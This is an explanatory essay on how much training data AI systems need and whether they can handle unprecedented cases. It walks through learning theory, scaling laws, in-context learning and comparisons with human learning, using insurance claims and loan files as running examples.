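# How much training data AI needs to replace human workers, and whether it can handle situations it has never seen

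## What does the argument claim?

An insurance claims handler decides whether a policy covers each reported loss and how much the insurer should pay. Most claims, such as those for a cracked windscreen or a burst pipe, look like thousands of earlier ones, but occasionally one resembles none of them. Suppose a home policy covers water escaping from "fixed domestic installations", and the water came from a 900-litre aquarium that the tenant had plumbed into the kitchen supply. Neither the policy wording nor any earlier claim settles whether the policy covers the damage.

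People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will fully replace this worker often point to the aquarium. They reason that current AI systems learn from examples and that the odd claims have none, so a machine may handle the routine claims while a person still handles the rest. The same reasoning applies to medicine, law, management and any other work that regularly involves cases nobody has seen before. The argument depends mostly on two factual questions: how many examples learning takes, and what a system does when it has none.

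A *learned system* is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules such as "refuse if the premium is unpaid". The program contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its builders show it *training examples*, which here would be past claims and the decisions handlers made on them. An algorithm then nudges the parameters until the program's outputs match the recorded decisions. The *training distribution* is the range of cases the examples are drawn from, with the frequency of each kind.

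*Generalisation* means performing well on claims that were not among the examples. A system without it could only look up claims it had already seen. A new burst pipe differs from every old one in its date, address and cost, but the system can handle it because the examples include many burst pipes. The aquarium claim requires *extrapolation*, which means generalising to cases outside the range that the examples cover. Writers disagree about where that range ends. In the argument about jobs, a case usually counts as outside when its *kind* is missing from the examples, even if every word on the claim form is familiar.

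An older system might have learned almost entirely from one insurer's files. Today's language models learn in stages, and "example" means something different in each. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage, the model mostly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. *Post-training* then uses demonstrations, ratings and practice tasks to teach or bring out particular skills. Much of the practice is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. An *RL environment* is the setting for this practice, such as a mock claims desk with invented claims and automatic scoring. Finally, in *in-context learning*, the model picks up a task from its input, such as the insurer's manual and three worked cases, without any change to its parameters.

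These stages complicate the argument because pretraining can cover material relevant to a case that is new to the firm. The insurer has no record of a plumbed-in aquarium, but pretraining text contains a good deal of legal argument about what counts as a fixture in a house.

### The premises and the two conclusions

The argument runs as follows.

1. To perform reliably on a kind of case, a learned system needs enough examples of that kind.
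2. Judgement-heavy work keeps producing kinds of case with too few examples, or none.
3. On those cases the system has to extrapolate, and it extrapolates unreliably.
4. So some of the work stays with people.

*Judgement-heavy work* is work that requires decisions that can't be settled by rules or by a record of similar cases with known outcomes. Its unusual cases tend to form a *long tail*, which means that there are many kinds and each is rare, but together they make up a noticeable share of all cases.

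The argument depends heavily on how broadly it defines "kind". If every burst pipe is its own kind, then it is false that a system needs examples of each kind, since learned systems routinely handle new burst pipes. If a kind is as broad as "water damage", the aquarium is not a new kind, and new kinds stop appearing. The argument needs a definition between these two and must use it consistently. It also depends on how many examples are "enough", since an insurer can write ten examples of a kind in an afternoon but nobody can write a million.

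Even if all of that is true, the conclusion depends on two more assumptions. First, people must handle unprecedented cases better than the machine does, since a claims handler who can only guess adds little. Second, the cases must matter enough to justify paying people to handle them. If only one claim in ten thousand is unprecedented, and most of those claims are small, an insurer could let the machine get them wrong and compensate the customers who complain.

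The conclusion has a weak form and a strong form, which are easy to confuse. In the weak form, the shortage of examples delays automation or leaves some of the work to people. This allows for someone inventing a method that needs fewer examples, whether next year or in thirty years. In the strong form, no learned system will ever achieve *full automation* of such a job, meaning that it does every task, including the exceptions, with no person performing or checking them. Some who hold the strong form base it on the claim that no dataset could ever be enough.

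Facts about present systems can support the weak conclusion, but they cannot establish the strong one. That would require a reason why learning from examples must always fail on new kinds of case, and a reason why this does not apply to people. People also learn from limited experience, so an argument that no learner can deal with unprecedented cases would imply that human claims handlers can't either.

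Much of the public disagreement about automation is only about when it will happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, AI that outdoes any human expert, in 2027. Erdil gave 2040 as his median year for full automation. The gap matters a great deal to a forty-five-year-old worker, but neither forecast allows for a permanent limit on what AI can automate.

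### Prediction and judgement

"Judgement" is a slippery word, and three economists have given it a usefully narrow meaning. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, separate assigning probabilities to outcomes, which they call prediction, from assigning values to the consequences, which they call judgement. The formal version is older. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard problem of choosing under uncertainty:

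$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

Here $x$ is the action, $\theta$ is the true state of affairs, $s$ is the available signal, $F(\theta \mid s)$ gives the probabilities of the possible states given the signal, and $u(x,\theta)$ is the value of an action in a given state. Prediction supplies $F$. Agrawal and his co-authors assume that somebody has to spend time and thought working out $u$, which textbooks usually take as known. They reserve the word "judgement" for this work.

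Their own illustration is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment, and the same reasoning applies to insurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model puts the chance of fraud on a £2,000 claim at 10%. Paying the claim then has an expected loss of £200, while refusing it has a 90% chance of turning away an honest customer. If the insurer puts the cost of that mistake at £100, refusing has an expected loss of £90 and is the better choice. If the insurer puts it at £1,000, the expected loss is £900 and the insurer should pay. The prediction is the same in both cases, so unless fraud detection became nearly certain, the insurer would still have to judge how bad it is to disbelieve an honest customer.

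So the aquarium claim may lack examples in two ways. There may be no record of how such cases turn out, so there is no data for predicting the outcome. Or there may be many recorded outcomes but no data on how to value them, in which case recording more outcomes will not help.

Agrawal and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume, rather than prove, that only humans can exercise judgement. They made this assumption because in 2018 an AI had no way to infer what people value, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings. But handlers' decisions give evidence of their values, and a system with ten thousand of those decisions can learn to predict what an experienced handler would do. For familiar cases, judgement then becomes another thing to predict. The economists themselves suggest that greater use of human judgement may create opportunities to study and program it.

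Their model also suggests that a system that extrapolates badly may still take over work from people. Machines handle the most common situations, because experience has shown what to do in each. They also handle the very rarest, because nobody can identify those situations well enough to improve on a default rule, and a machine can apply a default rule as well as anyone. People keep the situations in between. Agrawal and his co-authors offer this as speculation, and it depends on having a good default rule. "Pay anything odd under £500" is a tolerable rule for an insurer, but a hospital would struggle to find an equivalent. Still, the model contradicts the assumption that human jobs are safer when the cases are stranger. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, give a further reason to doubt that people will keep the work. They find in a companion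 model that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have made the decision better.

### From Marcus to Sutskever

In January 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus set out a full case against learning from examples. His paper *Deep Learning* (Marcus 2018) listed ten concerns about the method behind most modern AI, which fits networks of many layers to data. He argued that these networks generalise well only when they have a lot of data and the test cases resemble the training cases, so that they can interpolate, or fill in between known examples. He granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but data are never infinite. He also thought the method suited stable domains such as Go, whose rules never change, better than politics and economics, which change constantly. His example was Google Flu Trends,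 which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. It did well at first, then missed the peak of the 2013 season. This problem is now called *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it is used on.

For extrapolation, Marcus returned to his own 1997 experiment, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output. The training examples were all even. The networks correctly copied even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14. Adding units or layers made no difference. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks never had to produce a 1 in the last place during training. "Copy the number" and "copy the number, but end with 0" fit the examples equally well. A person would choose the first because of a *prior*, which is what a learner assumes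 or already knows before seeing the examples of a new task. Marcus draws a strict boundary around the features that varied in training, and an unusual claim made up of familiar words and concepts may well fall inside it.

The networks Marcus discussed mostly learned one task each, and some of his criticisms no longer hold. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, noted that people can use the word at once, and objected that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. Models can now do this through in-context learning. Marcus allowed for progress by putting "thus far" in most of his headings, and he proposed supplementing deep learning with other techniques, so he was arguing for the weak conclusion.

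Nearly eight years later, Ilya Sutskever, one of the people who had built the field, made a similar complaint. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 image-recognition paper that Marcus had used to show how much data the method needed. Its model had 60 million parameters and was trained on about a million pictures in roughly a thousand categories. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence.

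Sutskever tried to explain why models that passed very hard tests had so little economic effect. He described a model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He suspected this happens partly because companies design RL environments with the public tests in mind. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours and also did well. This is an expert's impression of the models of 2025. He called it "super obvious" but gave no measurement for it.

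Patel divided the problem into two questions. First, why are models less *sample efficient* than people, meaning that they need so much more data to reach a given level of skill? He returned to that comparison in a 2026 essay. Second, why is it so hard to teach a model what one wants it to learn? This question would remain even if models needed no more data than people. Patel's example was a senior researcher whose juniors watch him work, read his code and pick up his way of thinking, without anyone scoring each step. A trainee claims handler learns in much the same way. A model in reinforcement learning needs a score, so somebody has to build the mock claims desk and decide what the right answer to the aquarium claim is. When the right answer is a matter of judgement, scores are as hard to supply as examples.

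Sutskever made the best-known recent statement of the premises, but he rejects the strong conclusion. He thinks both problems have a solution. He said present methods will "go some distance and then peter out", but he thinks human learning shows that something better is possible, and he expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. He also predicted in a speech at the University of Toronto that AI will one day do everything people can do, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*.

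The main opposing view is that today's kind of model is already the right one, and that further training will make more situations familiar and improve how the model handles unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go is settled and that the technology "is going to go to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

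## How many examples does a learner need in theory?

The first premise of the argument is that a learned system needs "enough" examples of a kind of case. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what programs can learn from data, can turn "enough" into a number once someone specifies what the learner already assumes. Much of the field descends from a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant, which defined success as probably ending up with a rule that is approximately correct. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the work that followed. Success is only probable because a learner can be unlucky in the examples it gets, and the rule is only approximately correct because a learner might have to see every possible case to rule out every rare exception.

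### Counting the candidate rules

Suppose a bank wants a program to learn from old loan files which borrowers repay. Each file records the outcome and 20 yes/no features, such as whether the borrower has a job. The program starts with a list $H$ of candidate rules, throws out every rule that gets any old file wrong, and keeps one of the survivors. If some rule on the list is right about every file, then $m$ examples are sufficient when

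$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the bank will tolerate on new files, and $\delta$ is the risk it will accept that the learned rule has a higher error rate. The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* credit the result to Haussler (1988).

The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the full proof, which is short. A bad rule is one that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of files. Its chance of getting one random file right is less than $1-\varepsilon$, so its chance of getting $m$ independent files right is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all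 $m$ files right is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

Suppose the bank accepts a 1% error rate ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and a 5% risk of failure ($\delta = 0.05$), and knows that the right rule is a simple conjunction, which is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "has a job and has never missed a payment". For each of the 20 features, the rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore the feature. That makes $3^{20}$ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion, and the bound comes to about 2,500 files. So few files can be enough to choose among billions of rules because a rule that is wrong on 1% of files has only about one chance in 80 billion of making no mistakes on 2,500 of them.

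Now suppose the bank knows nothing about the rule. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, distinct files, and any way of sorting them into good and bad could be the right one. The number of candidate rules is $2^{2^{20}}$, which has more than 300,000 digits. The bound comes to about 73 million files, roughly seventy times the number of distinct files.

The 73 million is an overestimate, because the bound guarantees that $m$ examples are enough, but fewer may also be enough. With no assumptions about the rule, a program can only memorise the files it has seen and guess the rest. If all the distinct files were equally common, it would reach 1% error after about 4 million examples. That is nearly four times the number of distinct files, because random draws often repeat files the program has already seen.

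Both calculations used the same features, tolerance and procedure. Only the prior changed, and the bound rose from 2,500 to 73 million examples. The number of examples a job requires therefore depends on what the learner knows or assumes when it starts.

Real lending also violates some of the assumptions behind the 2,500 figure. Two borrowers with identical files can behave differently, so no rule will be right about every file. The bank can then only hope for an error rate within one percentage point of the best conjunction's. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a bound for this case that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. For the same loan files, it comes to about 510,000 examples.

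Neither bound holds under distribution shift, such as when a recession changes who applies for loans and who repays them. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rainforest.

The error rate is also an average over all files, weighted by how common each kind is, and this limitation matters a good deal for work that relies on judgement. If loans to fishing cooperatives make up half a percent of files, a rule can get every one of them wrong and still meet the 1% target. A claims program could likewise meet the target while mishandling every claim involving a plumbed-in aquarium.

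### No free lunch

The loan example suggests that a learner with no prior can only memorise, and the *no-free-lunch theorem* makes this precise. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves a version for learning programs that get fewer examples than half the number of possible cases, which for the loan files means fewer than 524,288. For any such program, there is a perfectly consistent rule on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 12.5% or more. A different program that happened to start with the right assumptions would learn the same rule easily.

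The proof starts with a file the program has not seen. All the possible rules can be paired so that the two rules in each pair disagree about this file and agree about every other. Both rules produce the same training examples, so the program cannot tell which is true. Whatever it answers is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Averaged over all possible rules, its answers on unseen files are no better than coin tosses. Ben David (2024) concludes in his lecture slides that no learning is possible without prior knowledge.

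The theorem applies to human loan officers too, so it does not prove the strong conclusion. It also gives equal weight to every possible rule. Nearly all of these rules are patternless tables of yeses and noes, and if the world worked that way, nobody could learn from experience.

Real data are much more orderly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) examines this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a set of data. Labels picked at random almost never have a description much shorter than the full list of labels, while real datasets compress a great deal. Modern neural networks tend to learn simple patterns. This tendency is a prior that suits a very wide range of real problems, so the theorem does not rule out one system that learns most of the things people care about. The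 tendency can still lead to the wrong rule, as it did in Marcus's number-copying networks, which learned a simple rule that fitted every example.

The prior has to be fairly specific to be of much use. Today's language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) works out how many examples a learner needs in the worst case if it assumes only that some transformer of a given size can do the task. The number is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of layers, divided by the error rate $\varepsilon$. For a network with a billion parameters and 30 layers, a 1% error rate would take about 3 trillion examples, each with its intermediate steps written out. The paper also proves that no other way of using those steps does better in the worst case. Real tasks, such as processing loan applications, need far fewer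 examples because they are nowhere near the worst case. Knowing only the size of the network is therefore little help in estimating how much data a task needs.

### Why the last errors cost most

A *learning curve* shows how the error on new cases falls as the number of examples $D$ grows. It often follows a power law, at least over some range:

$$\text{error} \approx c\,D^{-b}$$

The constant $c$ sets the starting level and the exponent $b$ sets how fast the error falls. Cutting the error to a tenth takes $10^{1/b}$ times as many examples. The bound for noise-free files corresponds to $b = 1$, so a tenfold cut takes ten times the data. The bound for noisy files corresponds to $b = 0.5$, and then the same cut takes 100 times the data. At $b = 0.3$ it takes about 2,150 times. Suppose a program reaches 10% error after 1,000 loan files:

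| Exponent $b$ | Files for 10% error | Files for 1% error | Files for 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 2.15 million | 4.6 billion |

At $b = 0.5$, cutting error from 10% to 1% takes 99,000 extra files, or 11,000 per percentage point. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes 9.9 million extra files, or 11 million per point, which is a thousand times as many. Whether the second reduction is worth the extra data depends on the job.

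One reason each improvement takes more examples than the last is that common mistakes disappear early. If the program mishandles self-employed borrowers, who make up a tenth of all borrowers, the next hundred files will contain about ten corrections. The mistakes that remain mostly involve rare cases. If a kind of loan turns up on average once in 10,000 files, the other 9,999 are of little help with it. Noise raises the number of examples needed further, because when borrowers with identical files behave differently, only a large sample can show that one rule is slightly better than another.

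Both effects come from drawing examples at random. A bank that searched for unusual loans, or had its staff invent some, could do better than the curve. A better prior can also lower the whole curve or make it steeper. The power law is a pattern that researchers observe in a given setup, and changing the setup can change the pattern.

### How much data would an infinitely large model save?

The best-known learning curves for language models come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models to find the best way of dividing a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more training text. They measured text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and performance by *loss*, which is how badly the model predicts the next token on average. Their formula for the loss is

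$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The size term, $A/N^\alpha$, is the extra loss from having too few parameters. The data term, $B/D^\beta$, is the extra loss from having too little text. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same amount of computing on 300 billion tokens.

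Patel relies on this formula in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to answer the objection that models need so much data only because they are still smaller than a brain. Larger models do reach a given loss with fewer tokens, but he replies that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data only about tenfold, whereas he thinks people learn from thousands to millions of times less. Anyone can check the tenfold figure, but his estimate for people needs separate examination.

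Training takes computing roughly in proportion to $N \times D$. At the best division of a fixed budget, making the model 1% bigger and the dataset 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged. A 1% increase in $N$ lowers the size term by about $\alpha$%, and a 1% decrease in $D$ raises the data term by about $\beta$%. Those changes have to cancel, so

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

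Now let $N$ become infinite. The size term vanishes, so the model can afford a larger data term and still have the same loss. Call the smaller amount of data $D'$. Then

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The saving depends only on the two exponents, not on $A$, $B$ or $E$, and researchers have revised the exponents since 2022. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fit was faulty. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the predictions worse. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, to 217 of the Chinchilla runs.

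| Fit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Data saving from infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times |

So Patel's arithmetic is right, and slightly generous to large models. Using the 2024 constants, an infinitely large model would need roughly 200 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, which used 1.4 trillion. Adjusting the constants would not easily overturn this result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal in practice, which makes the saving $2^{1/\beta}$. For a thousandfold saving, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.1, far below any of these estimates.

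The derivation requires a model that starts with the best balance of size and data, about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train small models on far more text than this, because small models are cheaper to run. If a hypothetical model had 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, then by the 2024 constants an infinitely large model would match it with about 90 billion tokens, less than 1/160 as many. Most of that reduction comes from correcting the imbalance, since a balanced model with 34 billion parameters would match it with about 650 billion tokens. Patel guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If they train on 100 trillion tokens, that is 20 per parameter, so his starting point may be about right for them.

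A weaker part of the argument is the extrapolation to an infinitely large model. In the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues studied, the formula did badly only for five models with very few tokens per parameter, and an infinitely large model would have even fewer. Those five models had unusually high losses, so the real saving with the same training method might be smaller than sevenfold. The formula also extrapolates poorly in general. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the difference in computing between the small and large runs grew.

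The formula covers models that see fresh text throughout training, so it does not show how much a model could learn from a small dataset by training on it repeatedly. Its constants are also specific to one family of methods and one mixture of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that produce text by removing noise from a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. For these models, the best balance used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's, although model size and data still grew at about the same rate. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, other researchers found that models needed fewer tokens per parameter when the text was of higher quality.

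Most importantly for the argument about jobs, the loss is an average over all the training text. Suppose one token in a million is about marine insurance, and a model goes from hopeless to expert at the subject, cutting its loss on those tokens from 10 to 2. Its average loss falls by 0.000008, too little to notice on a chart. A model's overall loss is therefore almost no help in estimating how many examples it would need to learn marine insurance.

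Patel's argument shows that enlarging today's models, with the same training method, would not make them learn to predict text from as little data as he thinks people need. It does not rule out another method, and Patel himself concludes that people are on a different curve, which implies that a better method exists.

### Learning from a prompt

A claims handler who puts examples in a language model's prompt relies on in-context learning, and the loan calculation helps explain how a handful of examples can be enough. Suppose pretraining has narrowed the plausible rules to 1,000, and any two of them disagree on half of all cases. Each example eliminates about half of the wrong rules, so 15 examples identify the right one with 95% confidence. If the rules disagree on only 1% of cases, telling even two of them apart takes about 300 random examples. A prompt works well when the plausible rules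 are few and very different, or when it states the rule.

*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) derives an error bound that separates the number of tasks in pretraining from the number of examples in the prompt. The number of pretraining tasks the model needs depends on how varied the tasks are. Once it has trained on enough of them, the number of features in each case no longer affects how quickly extra examples in the prompt reduce the error. For the bank, going from 20 features to 200 would not necessarily require many more examples in the prompt, provided that the model had already learned from enough related lending problems.

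However, *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error of every learned prediction method, no matter how many tasks it has trained on. Training on more tasks helps the model choose a good procedure for learning from prompts, but the examples in the prompt are still its only evidence about the new task. If those examples are consistent with two answers, the model must rely on its prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the prior does "real statistical work" in such cases, and warns that the procedure learned in pretraining may fail on a prompt from an unfamiliar family of tasks.

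These results change the first premise of the argument. A model can perform well on a kind of case with few or no examples of it, as long as its training covered the wider family. But the theory still assumes that training resembles use. That assumption now applies to tasks instead of cases, since the proofs draw the new task from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. A theorem can't establish whether the aquarium claim meets this condition.

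The mathematics also deals mostly with simpler tasks than office work. According to *Diffusion Transformers are Provably Optimal In-context Generators* (2026), most results for finite numbers of examples concern predicting a single value. The paper extends the theory to generating whole outputs from demonstrations. A claims handler has to produce a reasoned letter as well as a figure, and theory has only begun to cover that kind of writing.

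Some errors would remain however much a model was trained. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, show that error cannot fall below a certain level if the prompt cannot carry enough information to tell two tasks apart. In their example, patients with slightly different conditions report the same number on a ten-point pain scale, and the best the model can do is aim for the middle of the range. More data and larger models do not help, because the missing information never reaches the system. Mguni and colleagues connect this to the no-free-lunch theorem and present it as a limit on solving every problem through prompts alone, but a doctor who had only the number would be in the same position. They suggest giving the system more sources of information, such as images or an external memory, just as a claims handler with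 an ambiguous form would ask for photographs.

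## Do people really learn from far less data?

People seem to be the best evidence that learning can take far fewer examples than current AI models use. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he called the gap "close to a million fold".

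That description fits only the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million words, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. The ratio reaches a million at 200 trillion tokens. Patel also counts one token per word, but many words take more than one, so the true ratios are a little lower.

Estimates for people vary as well. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a soft upper limit of a million words a month on the speech around a child. Children who grow up with little talk around them may hear a tenth of that. By the age of 20, a keen reader may have taken in 400 million words, and someone with little language and no reading about 30 million. Dividing typical training sets by these figures gives the following ratios:

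| Person | Words so far | Ratio at 10 trillion tokens | Ratio at 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read 20-year-old (Frank) | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Adult (Patel) | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 20-year-old with little language (Frank) | 30 million | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| 5-year-old with little language (Frank) | 6 million | 1.7 million | 17 million |

These ratios don't account for what the person and the model each learn. A model's training text covers tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages that the 20-year-old never learned. The essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that even a weak language model from 2024 covered far more subjects than any one person knows. Some of the extra data goes toward teaching the model those additional subjects.

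A fairer test would give a model only as many words as a child gets. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained this way produced incoherent text at best and could not learn from a prompt. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, tests how much better researchers can do. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) invited entries for the fourth round, whose standard tracks allow fewer than 100 million or 10 million words. By Frank's upper estimate, a child has received 100 million words by about the age of eight.

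The contest is more generous than it looks. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may train on the text ten times and use as much computing as they like. The contest's aim is also fairly narrow. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes it as human-level syntax from limited data, so success would mean that a child's supply of words is enough to learn grammar. Frank's example of what a child can do with little language was learning the rules of a new board game at school, which takes much more than grammar.

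### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

People don't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains. Frank mentions theories that infants are born with some idea of objects, agents and events, or with brains wired to form such ideas quickly. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome is actually about 750 megabytes, since it has 3 billion letters at two bits each. Patel thinks evolution supplied good settings and goals for learning, and that people learn the rest during their lifetimes.

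The genome is too small for people to inherit anything like a model's parameters, but they could still inherit a very good prior, because priors can be short. In the loan example, a one-sentence prior cut the bound from 73 million files to 2,500. A genome has room for many priors of that length, though nobody has shown that it contains any that useful.

Gwern doubts another possible explanation, that evolution found a much better learning algorithm. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but he reports that none outperforms backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters. He adds that the human brain increasingly looks like a scaled-up primate brain, with no obvious special feature.

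A more popular objection is that Patel counted only words, though children also see, hear, touch and move. Patel estimates that including these experiences would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the gap narrows, with models getting 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a person.

Patel answers that blind and deaf people miss much of this sensory input and are just as intelligent. This is good evidence against explanations that rely on the quantity of sensory data, because most of that data is visual and people blind from birth do without it. But blind people still touch things, move around and talk to others, so some sensory experience may be essential even if no single sense is. Patel also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no measurement, and a child in a signing family may see as much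 language as other children hear.

Gwern objects that raw sensory data is highly repetitive. Someone who sits in a room looking at a screen receives an enormous number of bits, nearly all predictable from the moment before. If sensory data explained why people learn so quickly, training on images or on robots' movements should also have made models learn much faster, but he finds no large gain from either.

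Children may get better data as well as more of it. Adults simplify their speech for them and respond to what they say, and children can ask questions or try things out. Frank thinks this could account for part of the gap. Gwern doubts that children choose their data well, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times.

The last common objection is that the brain is larger. It has about 100 trillion synapses, against Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. By the Chinchilla formula, however, even making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs only about sevenfold. Gwern proposes avoiding this limit by changing the training method. He would train enormous networks on small, varied datasets with unusually large adjustments at each step, hoping that they would perform badly for a long time and then settle on a solution that generalises far better.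 He calls the idea speculative and suggests testing it on models with several trillion parameters.

### Taking away people's priors

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, they should slow down when that knowledge stops helping. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a simple platform game. Without being told the rules, players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers made several versions with the same underlying layout and shortest route, and recruited 120 new players online for each.

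| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
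| All these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 did. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, which suggests the 20-minute average understates the difficulty. These players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

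The eleven-fold slowdown shows how much people rely on priors, but not how they compare with a machine, because the full game was too large for the learning programs of the time. Dubey and colleagues made that comparison on a smaller game. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses when it looked normal and 6,500 when new textures hid the familiar cues. A reinforcement-learning program that started from scratch took about 4 million either way. Hiding the cues therefore cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The remaining gap could come from the priors that players kept, a better learning algorithm, or both.

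Experiments like this are central to blogger Samuel Knoche's June 2026 argument for "dissolving" the gap. He argues that most comparisons are between an experienced person and an untrained network. In his view, a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons are only the final stage of learning to drive, after nearly two decades of learning how objects move and how people behave. Likewise, a language model that already knows a lot can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

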